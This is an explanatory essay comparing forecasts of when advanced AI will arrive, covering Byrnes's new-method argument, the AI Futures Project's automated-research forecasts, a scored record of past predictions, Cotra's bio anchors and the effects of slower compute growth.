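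One reader of Byrnes's post argued that progress would be fairly continuous, because weaker versions of the new method would come first and developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models. He expected a company with far more chips to automate much of AI research with a weaker version more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also pointed out that chess and Go programs took years to get from the level of good players to beyond the best. From DeepMind's Go results, he estimated that this step would take 30 to 300 times as much compute even if developers adapted their methods well at each scale.

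Byrnes had written in his post that a gradual rise needs some obstacle that takes a long time to remove but doesn't stop early versions from being impressive, and that he couldn't think of one. The reader suggested as an obstacle that early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a lot of research. Another reader said that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that are each useful. A third answered that people copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

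The reader who expected gradual progress seems to have the better case, because developers can benefit from a partly working method by combining it with what they already have. He noted that the main idea behind language models would fit in a short guide, yet turning it into today's systems took years of research. Byrnes could still be right if the pieces of the new method are useless on their own, but he offers little evidence for that beyond his view of how the brain works.

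### Forecasting automated research

If AI systems speed up research, effective compute no longer grows at a fixed rate. In the invented example where effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a constant 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress would cut the wait from 2.8 years to 1.6. If the speed-up grew over time, the wait would be even shorter.

The figure of 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In autumn 2026 METR studied research inside Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI systems caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

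From this, all the forecasters concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

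Extrapolating engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated puts it in late 2027. The full model, which includes the way better AI speeds up research, gives a median of February 2027 across the simulations that match METR's estimate. Most of these results extrapolate the same recent acceleration at a few companies, so they are not fully independent support for similar dates.

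The group had previously relied more directly on compute. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts by estimating the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose over all its human software engineers. They first based this requirement on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length was enough. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and measure how long the remainder takes to double. One doubling raises the speed-up from 1.5 to 2, and the next raises it to 3.

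The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in both directions. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that by the end of 2025, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction had moved to around 2030 and the group's date for superintelligence to 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong, so the new dates may be wrong for the same reason.

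METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. That analysis would be the best evidence for or against Erdil's argument. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, although he had expected METR's result.

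Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasts rely on tasks a computer can grade, which are tidier than real work. Data from OpenAI and Google show that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work inside those companies. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, so Naam and METR could both be right about different companies or different kinds of work.

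### The record so far

These forecasts refer to different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecast | Main basis | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Growth in effective compute | Transformative AI | Median 2029 |
| Erdil | Growth in revenue and in compute for running AI | All remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Byrnes | A guess about when somebody finds a new method | Superintelligence | Probably 2030–2050 |
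| Lifland and colleagues | Growing speed-up of research | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

None of these dates has passed, but forecasters made many predictions about the last few years that can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts for the previous 18 months, including his own, which had been more optimistic than most.

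| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
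| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the same pattern in a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters did especially badly on AI.

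Some forecasts were close, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and later raised that estimate to 75%. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

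### Which measure was wrong?

A forecast based on compute can be wrong because compute grew faster than expected or because methods improved faster than expected, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish between the two. A forecaster can tell which happened only if they predicted compute and efficiency separately.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's 2020 assumptions with later data and finds that she was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. So her main error was the pace of invention. She assumed that efficiency would grow 1.3-fold a year, but in the later data it grows 3.0-fold, while real compute grows 3.6-fold. At the later rates, developers would close a 1,000-fold gap in about 2.9 years. With her efficiency assumption and the same growth in real compute, they would take about 4.5 years.

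She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding about matching AlexNet, then lowered the rate because nobody can directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and efficiency seems to improve much faster on tasks at the frontier. She had also written that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

That looks like clear evidence that Cotra underestimated invention, but part of her error could be about compute. If the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, some of the 3.0-fold rate comes from larger runs rather than new ideas. In that case, a forecaster who concluded that ideas raise efficiency about four times as fast as Cotra thought would overestimate efficiency gains in a period when runs stop growing.

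It is harder to tell whether Todd's forecasts missed because he misjudged compute or ideas, since his two mistakes were about the overall pace of progress and how to read a scale. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between that and the older trend. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The surprise in mathematics is a little more informative, because training compute alone didn't predict it. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

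The record doesn't settle the longer forecasts. Fast progress on tests is some evidence against Erdil's caution, but his forecast is about when AI can do all remote work, and it still can't. Byrnes expected language models to be impressive and to stall later, so their success doesn't refute him. His forecast is hard to test before the new method appears, whereas Erdil's implies that growth in AI revenue should already be slowing.

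### If growth in compute slows

The forecasts differ most in what they imply would happen if compute growth slowed. An extrapolation like the Direct Approach implies that advanced AI would be delayed but would still arrive. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a developer with a fixed budget gains effective compute every year because chips get cheaper and methods improve. In the invented example, if spending stopped growing while chips became 1.3 times as cost-effective each year and methods kept improving 3-fold, developers would close the 1,000-fold gap in about 5.1 years instead of 2.8.

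Erdil would expect a longer delay, because he thinks better methods depend on experiments and larger runs. If efficiency growth also fell, to 1.5-fold a year, the example would take about 10 years. A slowdown would also delay the chips that he thinks the world needs to run AI workers. Automating remote work could then take longer than 20 years, even if someone had already trained a good enough system.

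The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on when the slowdown begins. Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to hold back progress before automation took effect. A slowdown that started before AI systems could do most of the research would therefore delay the arrival of those systems. A later slowdown would matter much less if progress had become self-sustaining, in the sense that Cunningham and colleagues define. Otherwise, automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments, as human researchers do.

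Limits on large data centres would slow language models but would not much change Byrnes's forecast for when advanced AI arrives. He thinks the important work happens in small experiments that researchers publish openly, and that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He also worries that opposition to language models helps the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.
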